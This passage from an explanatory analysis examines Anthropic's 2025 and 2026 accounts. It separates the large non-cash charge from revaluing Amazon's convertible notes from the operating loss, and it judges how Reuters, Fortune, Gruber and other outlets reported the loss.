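Anthropic's income statements therefore include almost the full cost of dilution from Amazon's notes, a fraction of the cost from staff awards and none of the cost from Google's shares. The charge depends on the form of the financing as well as its cost.

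It's also hard to blame the whole charge on a bad deal, because nobody was offering $83 a share in 2023 or 2024. Amazon took the risk that Anthropic would fail, and it gained a lot because Anthropic succeeded.

The $1.4 billion note from the fourth quarter of 2025 is the most likely to have been a real giveaway. If it converts at $5.05, Amazon received the right to about 277 million shares when other investors were paying around $25. Those shares were worth $6.9 billion, or $5.5 billion more than Amazon paid. About a sixth of the 2025 charge would then be a cost in the everyday sense. Even this discount can be defended, because Amazon had probably agreed to the price earlier, when $5.05 was close to the going rate, and in return Anthropic had a promise of funding it could plan around.

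### Whether the business made money

Anthropic's business lost money in 2025 whether or not the charge is a real cost. Its operating loss, which excludes the charge, was $8.06 billion, or 1.76 times revenue. Even if computing had been free, Anthropic's other running costs of $5.32 billion would have exceeded revenue by about $0.7 billion.

The way Anthropic records sales through resellers affects the ratio but not the loss. About 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud companies that resell Claude. According to the PitchBook analyst in EconoTimes, Anthropic records those sales at the full price the customer pays and treats the cloud company's fee as an expense. If it recorded only what it kept, revenue and costs would fall by the same amount.

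### Anthropic's adjusted measure

Anthropic also publishes an *adjusted operating result*, which excludes share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. No adjustment is needed for the charge because the unadjusted operating result already excludes it.

Nolan gives the adjusted margins (the adjusted result as a percentage of revenue) for the first two quarters of 2026, and Sacra gives the margin for the third. The approximate amounts below are these margins multiplied by revenue.

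| 2026, $ billion | January to March | April to June | July to September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Costs the adjusted measure leaves out | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| **Adjusted operating result** | **−0.6** | **+2.2** | **+2.5** |
| Adjusted margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

The adjustments turn a third-quarter loss into a profit of about $2.5 billion. Donation matching accounts for $2.0 billion of the $3.1 billion they exclude, so share-based pay was probably around $1.1 billion.

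Like the charge, share-based pay uses no cash and reflects a claim on the company's shares, but Anthropic gets a year of work from its staff in return. If it stopped giving them shares, it would have to pay them more cash or lose some of them. Anthropic received nothing in return for the charge in the year it appeared, because Amazon's money had already arrived. A reader can therefore consistently exclude the charge and count share-based pay, which is how the ordinary operating result is calculated.

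The donations are more of a judgement call. Shareholders bear their cost, but Anthropic could presumably stop making new promises to donate without losing customers, so leaving the donations out gives a better idea of whether selling Claude is profitable.

The adjusted measure also shows a loss for 2025. Nolan reports that the margin was much worse than −13% in every quarter before 2026.

### Zitron's objections and the filed accounts

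Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, is among the harshest critics of Anthropic's claims to be profitable. He makes his main argument in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* (Zitron, 2026), written in May, the day after the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic expected an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter. He attacks that leaked forecast and does not discuss the charge. Anthropic has since filed accounts for that quarter and the next, which address some of his objections better than others.

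He suspected that the profit depended on a private definition. The $559 million forecast did leave out share-based pay, according to press accounts that Rijo compared. The filed operating profit was well above that, at $974 million, even after deducting share-based pay. The adjusted result, which is the closest to the forecast in how it is calculated, was about $2.2 billion, almost four times the forecast.

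Zitron's objection about timing is stronger. He argued that Anthropic had publicised a profit in the one quarter when its costs were artificially low. Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, with a reduced fee in May and June while the service was starting up. At full price, those two months would have cost $2.5 billion, so a reduction of 39% or more would have been worth at least as much as the operating profit. Zitron did not know the size of the reduction, and it wouldn't have been a discount if Anthropic was getting less computing power in those months.

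The third quarter is a better test because Zitron expected the full SpaceX fee to apply then. Anthropic returned to an operating loss, of $567 million, as he had suggested it might. Without the $2.0 billion of donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion even while paying SpaceX full price, so the end of the SpaceX discount can't be the whole explanation for the loss.

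(The SpaceX contract may be part of the $5.0 billion of short-term computing that, as Rijo reported, also pushed up costs that quarter. Either side can end it on 90 days' notice, according to capefearadvisors, and at full price it costs $3.75 billion a quarter.)

He also claimed, more broadly, that Anthropic's costs rise in line with its revenue and always will. If they rose in proportion, each dollar spent on computing would bring in about the same revenue every quarter. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that each dollar brought in about 40 cents in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, counting the cost of training new models as well as serving customers.

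The third-quarter results also partly support Zitron here. Revenue per dollar of computing fell to $1.72. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion and its computing costs by $4.3 billion, or 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Over the full period since the end of 2025, the figure was about 46 cents. One quarter is too short to tell whether the improvement has ended or Anthropic was paying high prices during a shortage.

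Zitron also doubted Anthropic's revenue. In March 2026, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in a court filing that the company's revenue to date exceeded $5 billion. Zitron could not reconcile this with leaked figures suggesting that it earned almost that much in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Rao was probably giving the total to the end of 2025, or a cautious minimum. The filed revenue figures are $41 million for 2023, about $0.4 billion for 2024 and $4.585 billion for 2025, or about $5.0 billion in total. Filed revenue for the first quarter of 2026 was $4.73 billion, close to the leaked $4.8 billion.

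He also guessed that Anthropic might be counting customers' prepayments as revenue too early. A prospectus's accounts must follow American accounting rules, under which a company records a prepayment as revenue only as it delivers the service. That makes his guess less likely to be right, although auditors had not yet signed off on the 2026 figures.

The blogger John Gruber was just as dismissive after the September leak, writing in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (2026) that Anthropic fed stories about its profits to the press but would not make such claims in writing. Four weeks later, the public prospectus included the second-quarter operating profit. Gruber also compared the $42 billion loss with the claim that Anthropic was profitable "now". The loss was for 2025 and came mostly from the charge, while the claim was about 2026, so the loss is weak evidence about whether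 the claim was true.

### Xiaomi, Meituan and OpenAI

Other fast-growing companies have reported net losses far worse than their operating results. Two of the best-known are the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan, Chinese companies that listed in Hong Kong in 2018. Both had raised money by selling convertible preferred shares, which they recorded as liabilities and revalued as they grew.

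| | Operating result | Charge for revaluing financing | Net loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiaomi, 2017 | Profit of 12 billion yuan | 54 billion yuan | 44 billion yuan |
| Meituan, 2018 | Loss of 11 billion yuan | 105 billion yuan | 115 billion yuan |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Loss of $20.9 billion | Unknown, within a gap of $39.5 billion | $60.4 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Loss of $8.1 billion | About $33.9 billion | $42.0 billion |

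Xiaomi is the clearest example of a charge that hid a profitable business. Meituan is closer to Anthropic because it was also losing money on operations.

The form of the financing mattered in these cases too. Xiaomi and Meituan followed international accounting standards, whereas American companies usually classify redeemable preferred shares between debt and equity and exclude changes in their fair value from net income. Under American rules, Xiaomi would probably have reported a profit for 2017.

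At both companies, the preferred shares became ordinary shares at the listing and the charges stopped. Xiaomi recorded a gain of more than 12 billion yuan on its preferred shares in 2018, because they were worth less when they converted than at the end of 2017. Meituan reported a net profit of about 2 billion yuan in 2019, an improvement of almost 118 billion yuan in a year. Its operating result improved by only about 14 billion yuan, so most of the turnaround came from the end of the revaluations.

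Meituan's net result settled down after its listing, but Anthropic's may not. Anthropic's listing did not end its charges in the same way, because Amazon's ownership cap kept most of the notes from converting.

OpenAI is the closest business comparison, but its figures are less certain because it had not filed its 2025 accounts with the SEC. They became public through Zitron's reporting, which the Financial Times verified. The $39.5 billion gap between OpenAI's operating loss and net loss resembles Anthropic's. Capefearadvisors attributes it to the revaluation of convertible and preferred financing, which is a reasonable inference, but without a breakdown it is impossible to tell how much came from other items.

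How Anthropic compares with OpenAI depends on which loss one uses. Anthropic's 2025 net loss was 9.2 times its revenue, twice OpenAI's ratio of 4.6. Their operating losses, which reflect how they ran their businesses, were close, at 1.8 times revenue for Anthropic and 1.6 times for OpenAI.

### Choosing the right figure

The notes can also make Anthropic look less able to pay its debts than it is. In the autumn of 2026, it had about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count. Its balance sheet listed the notes at $130.5 billion, but repaying the principal would take about $6 billion.

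Computing contracts are a far bigger demand on Anthropic's cash. Tully found seven in the October prospectus, totaling $630 billion. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion, even if it doesn't need the capacity. The $441 billion is 3.6 times the $122 billion in cash and short-term investments that Tully reports. The payments are spread over many years, so Anthropic's ability to make them depends mostly on future revenue, and a 2025 loss of either kind doesn't help much in predicting that revenue.

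| Question | Figure to look at | Anthropic's figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the company using up cash? | Cash from operations | Outflow of about $2 billion in January–September 2025; inflow of $3.9 billion in January–June 2026 |
| Does revenue cover the running costs? | Operating result | Loss of $8.06 billion in 2025; loss of $1.26 billion in January–September 2026 |
| How much of the company do the notes take from other shareholders? | Shares promised under the notes, as a percentage of all shares after conversion | 1.84 billion of 14.77 billion, or 12.5% |
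| Can the company meet its obligations? | Cash and expected revenue, compared with contracts it cannot cancel | $122 billion in hand before the listing, against about $441 billion due over many years |

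## Judging how the press reported the loss

Reuters reported both of Anthropic's 2025 losses and described the charge correctly, but it didn't explain until the twelfth paragraph that most of the $42 billion net loss was not spending. Other outlets rewrote the story within hours, and at least one dropped that explanation.

### The Reuters exclusive

The headline on Wang's story mentions "surging costs" but no loss. The second paragraph opens with the "staggering" cost of Anthropic's ambitions, citing the $42 billion net loss and $518 billion of future computing commitments. Most people would conclude that Anthropic spent $42 billion in 2025. The story gives its actual running costs, $12.65 billion, six paragraphs later.

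Wang reports the operating loss in the third paragraph, early enough for most readers to see it, but describes it as "excluding writedowns of various liabilities". "Writedowns" is backwards, because Anthropic's liabilities had gone up in value. A company that writes down a liability lowers its recorded value, since it owes less than before, and records a gain.

The twelfth paragraph is much clearer. In it, Wang attributes roughly $34 billion of the loss to a rise in the estimated value of financing that could become Anthropic shares, "rather than money the company spent running its business". This is accurate, and a reader with no accounting knowledge can follow it.

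Wang does not identify the financing as convertible notes, name Amazon as the main holder or explain why the value rose. In the paragraph just before, Wang reports that Anthropic was expected to seek a valuation more than double the one from May, but does not explain that rising valuations led to the charge. Wang mentions Amazon ten paragraphs later, near the end of the story, as an early partner and cloud supplier.

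Reporters may have had trouble telling from the draft who held the notes, because Anthropic's lists of principal holders cover only voting securities. But Amazon's annual report, which had been public for months, valued its Anthropic notes at $45.8 billion. Even if reporters had no time on the first evening, they could have linked the charge to Amazon's notes in a follow-up story.

### Nine reports of the 2025 result

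Some of Wang's mistakes spread to other outlets. According to an early copy of the Reuters story, Anthropic would spend the $518 billion "in coming year", which would be 41 times its running costs for 2025. The commitments cover about a decade. Reuters seems to have corrected this, because when Gruber quoted the story two days later, the word was "years". By then Kanchwala had repeated the one-year version in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*, written for the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper. Kanchwala also wrote that the prospectus "is out", four weeks before Anthropic published it.

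The word "writedowns" also appeared in InvestmentNews, a site for financial advisers. In *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, Almazora (2026) dropped the word "liabilities" and referred only to writedowns tied to earlier fundraising. That sounds as if the earlier investments had lost value, when they had become worth far more. It also contradicts the previous paragraph, where Almazora correctly explains the charge as an increase in value.

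Deutscher (2026), in *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* on the technology site SiliconANGLE, made a different mistake by describing the operating loss as a measure of spending alone and calculating that computing made up more than 91% of it. An operating loss is the amount by which costs exceed revenue, so a single cost cannot sensibly be a percentage of it. Computing was 58% of Anthropic's running costs. Deutscher mentions the $34 billion charge only as "related to the funding that Anthropic has raised", which a reader could mistake for bankers' fees.

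(Deutscher also notes that the Financial Times published details from the filing on the same evening as Reuters, so Reuters was not the only outlet with access to the figures.)

The most serious error is in Fortune. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, wrote that Anthropic was "burning cash" and had lost $42 billion, but did not mention the charge. Anthropic was using up cash in 2025, but at most about $8 billion of it went on operating losses. Nolan gives the $8.06 billion operating loss in the next paragraph without explaining why the net loss was about five times as large.

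The net loss had already been in print for a month without explanation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX's record IPO size or top it* (2026), a Bloomberg story from August, contrasts the $42 billion loss for 2025 with a positive adjusted operating result for the second quarter of 2026. The two figures cover different periods and measure different things. A section on the expense of training AI models, headed "Very High Cost", follows soon after, and readers could easily take that expense as the reason for the loss.

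The table covers nine articles and posts about the 2025 result. They are not a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common a given fault was in the wider coverage.

| Report | Loss in the headline | Where the charge is explained | Operating loss included? | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer (Bloomberg), 21 August | None | Nowhere | No | Compares a net loss with an adjusted operating profit |
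| The Next Web, August | None, but the net loss is in the line below | Nowhere | No | Sets a year's loss beside a quarter's revenue |
| Wang (Reuters), 28 September | None | Paragraph 12 | Yes | "Writedowns" of liabilities that rose |
| Dina (The Next Web), 29 September | Net loss | The line below the headline, then a section of its own | Yes, for 2024 too | No error about the loss |
| Nolan (Fortune), 29 September | "Steep losses", without a figure | Nowhere | Yes, for 2024 too | Treats the net loss as cash |
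| Deutscher (SiliconANGLE), 29 September | Operating loss | One vague sentence | Yes | Computing as 91% of the operating loss |
| Almazora (InvestmentNews), 29 September | None | First section after the introduction | Yes | Repeats "writedowns" |
| Kanchwala (Free Press Journal), 29 September | Net loss | In the same sentence as the net loss | Yes | $518 billion in one year |
| Gruber (Daring Fireball), 30 September | None | Nowhere | Yes, in a quotation | Leaves out the charge |

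An article could put the net loss in its headline and still explain it well. Dina's headline is "Anthropic lost $42bn in 2025", but the next line attributes most of the loss to the accounting charge, and a later section gives the operating loss for both 2024 and 2025. Dina also states that The Next Web had not seen the prospectus, whereas Kanchwala attributes figures to "the filing" as if the newspaper had read it.

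The Next Web covered the loss far better in September than in August, when it had only the net loss figure. None of the five articles that mention the charge connects it with Amazon's notes.

### Gruber's argument about profitability

Gruber's post does not mention the charge. He quotes the start of Wang's story, then skips to the paragraph about Anthropic's two largest customers, marking the cut with an ellipsis. In the early copy of the story, the last paragraph he cut explains the charge. He cut nine paragraphs on several subjects, so there is no reason to think he was hiding it, but readers could not have known from his post that about four-fifths of the $42 billion came from a revaluation.

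Right after the passage with the $42 billion loss, Gruber writes that anyone who believes Anthropic is profitable now is "as crazy as they are", which makes the net loss look like his evidence.

However, his later argument does not depend on the net loss. He writes that Anthropic spent $13 billion to make $5 billion. These are its 2025 running costs and revenue, rounded up. Neither figure includes the charge, so his point that the business lost a lot of money in 2025 still holds when the charge is excluded.

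He also claims that Anthropic was growing by selling computing power at a loss. The 2025 figures don't show whether he is right. Anthropic's computing bill was larger than its revenue, but it included training new models, which the company would have to pay for even if every sale were profitable. Sacra warns of the same problem in the 2026 figures, because the published computing costs do not separate serving customers from other work.

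Gruber also claims that costs were growing even faster than revenue. That was true in dollars in 2025, when costs rose by about $9.3 billion and revenue by $4.2 billion, which is why the operating loss widened. But revenue grew faster in percentage terms, by 1,088%, according to Nolan, compared with about 280% for running costs. The percentages were a better guide to what came next, because a company whose revenue grows several times as fast as its costs will soon close the gap between them if both trends continue. Anthropic nearly closed it in the first nine months of 2026.

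His claim about "now" was partly right. He published the post on the last day of the third quarter, in which Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million after its first operating profit in the second quarter. According to Deutscher, the Financial Times had reported that the company was on course for an *adjusted* operating profit that quarter, and that report was also right. Whether Anthropic was profitable that day depends on whether share-based pay and donations count as costs, not on the $42 billion.

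Gruber ends by quoting a joke from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, that Anthropic's valuation is minus 50 times its 2025 losses. Marcus was using the net loss, since the hoped-for $2 trillion valuation divided by $42 billion is about 48. Using the operating loss would give about 250. Marcus adds, "The more they lose, the more they win!" This is close to true of the charge, but it reverses cause and effect. Investors decided that Anthropic was worth more, and the higher valuation produced most of the loss.

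### Coverage from October onwards

Reuters explained the next leaked loss much better. In the first sentence of its 21 October story, it attributed the $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 "in large part" to a rise in the fair value of bonds convertible into shares. In September, it had put the equivalent explanation in paragraph twelve and called the bonds only "financing".

Two other headlines from the same day give opposite impressions of that loss. The headline of Quasim (2026), *Anthropic posts $80.7 billion loss in first half of 2026*, continues "as AI infrastructure costs surge". Computing costs had surged, to $8.9 billion for the half-year, but that is about a ninth of the loss, and revenue almost covered all of Anthropic's running costs. The headline of Walker (2026), on the site Radar Digital, gives the loss and adds that $72 billion of it "is an accounting adjustment".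 Someone who read only that headline could subtract the $72 billion and get a reasonable idea of the remaining loss.

After Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, reporters could read the income statement themselves. Nolan, who had described the 2025 loss as cash, now attributed $72.4 billion of the half-year loss to the increased value of convertible notes. The same article gives the operating loss, adjusted profit and cash from operations, each with a comparable figure or an explanation of what it leaves out. It is one of the most complete short accounts of the half-year, although Nolan does not mention that Amazon held the notes when explaining the charge.

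*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, doesn't specify in its headline which losses are giant. The description beneath the headline concerns $417 billion of future leases. A headline has little room for accounting, but "giant" fits only the net loss, because the operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, or about 4% of revenue.

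In *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, an article for Axios, Fried (2026) lists good and bad signs about the company. The bad signs include reliance on a few customers and long computing contracts, but not the net loss. The good signs include Anthropic's large cash balance, which suggests that the net losses did not come from spending. Fried also relays an investor's remark that Anthropic had made an operating profit. That was true of the second quarter but not of the half-year, and the article does not specify the period.

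The German newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung was more suspicious. Its headline, *Warum Anthropic 80 Milliarden Dollar Verlust flott wegrechnet*, means roughly "Why Anthropic briskly calculates away a loss of 80 billion dollars". Anyone can make the same subtraction from the published accounts, but the wording suggests a trick by the company. The summary below the headline is more useful because it links the "spectacular" accounting entries to technology companies financing one another. That comes closer to describing Amazon's part in the charge than the September articles did.

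A week later, a report in the newsletter The Deep View was further from the accounts than any of the September reports. Rubio-Licht (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* that computing costs largely drove the $23.3 billion net loss for the third quarter. According to Sacra, changes in the value of notes and similar financing accounted for $21.9 billion of that loss, or 94%. Expensive short-term computing helped push Anthropic back into an operating loss, but the whole operating loss was only 2.4% of the net loss.

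Rubio-Licht compares the quarter with a net loss of $12.1 billion a year earlier. Computing cannot explain that loss either, since Anthropic's computing bill for the first nine months of 2025 was only $4.4 billion. (The $12.1 billion also shows how the 2025 loss built up. With $13 billion lost in the first half of the year, it leaves about $16.9 billion for the fourth quarter.)

Explanations therefore improved at Reuters and Fortune but not everywhere. The public accounts and the size of the gap between net and operating losses probably both helped. For 2025, the net loss was about five times the operating loss, which a hurried reader might attribute to interest or tax. For the first half of 2026, it was more than 116 times the operating loss, and a reporter who saw both figures would have had to ask why.

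### Three recurring faults

**Some articles treat the net loss as money spent.** Verbs such as "burned" and "spent" are the obvious sign, but writers also make this mistake when they give the net loss and then explain it with the price of computing. Nolan's September article and Rubio-Licht's both do this, and so does the headline on Quasim's. The quickest check is to compare the loss with total running costs. Anthropic's were $12.65 billion, which is too little to explain a $42 billion loss.

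A report that gives the net loss and revenue but omits the operating loss can mislead even if both figures are correct. A reader who sees revenue of $4.6 billion and a loss of $42 billion will naturally add them and assume costs of about $46.6 billion, nearly four times the true running costs. The Next Web's August article made the comparison harder by pairing the 2025 loss with $11.5 billion of revenue from a single quarter of 2026.

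Writers can also blur the difference between operating profit and net income. In mid-August, Fortune (2026) quoted Avery Marquez of Renaissance Capital, who thought that getting close to "operating profitability" would make Anthropic's valuation seem less crazy. The article introduces the quotation by mentioning a profitable "bottom line", which normally means net income. Anthropic had already made an operating profit in the second quarter, but it had a net loss of $66.3 billion for that quarter.

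**Dismissing the whole loss as an accounting effect.** This fault is harder to notice because the writer usually explains the charge correctly but doesn't mention the rest of the loss. Mowshowitz came close to this in dismissing the loss for the first half of 2026. About $8.4 billion of that loss had nothing to do with the main charge, although most of that amount probably involved no cash either. The omission would matter more for 2025, because the rest of that year's loss is an $8 billion loss from running the business.

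### A model report of the 2025 result

A news article can explain a charge like this one well in a few sentences. Asianet Newsable, relaying the Financial Times, did so for OpenAI's 2025 accounts. It explained that investors held rights to convert their money into a stake, and that American accounting rules treated those rights as liabilities. The liabilities grew as OpenAI's valuation rose, which led to a charge of roughly $30 billion. The article added that the charge was unlikely to recur.

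For Anthropic, the operating loss should come first because it shows whether customers' payments covered the cost of the business. The net loss belongs in the report too, since it is the official result and readers will see it elsewhere. Two sentences are enough for both losses, the charge and its cause:

> Anthropic lost $8.06 billion running its business in 2025, on revenue of $4.59 billion. Its net loss was almost $42 billion because it also recorded a charge of about $34 billion that involved no cash payment. The charge arose because the company's rising valuation increased the value of notes that can convert into its shares, most of them held by Amazon.
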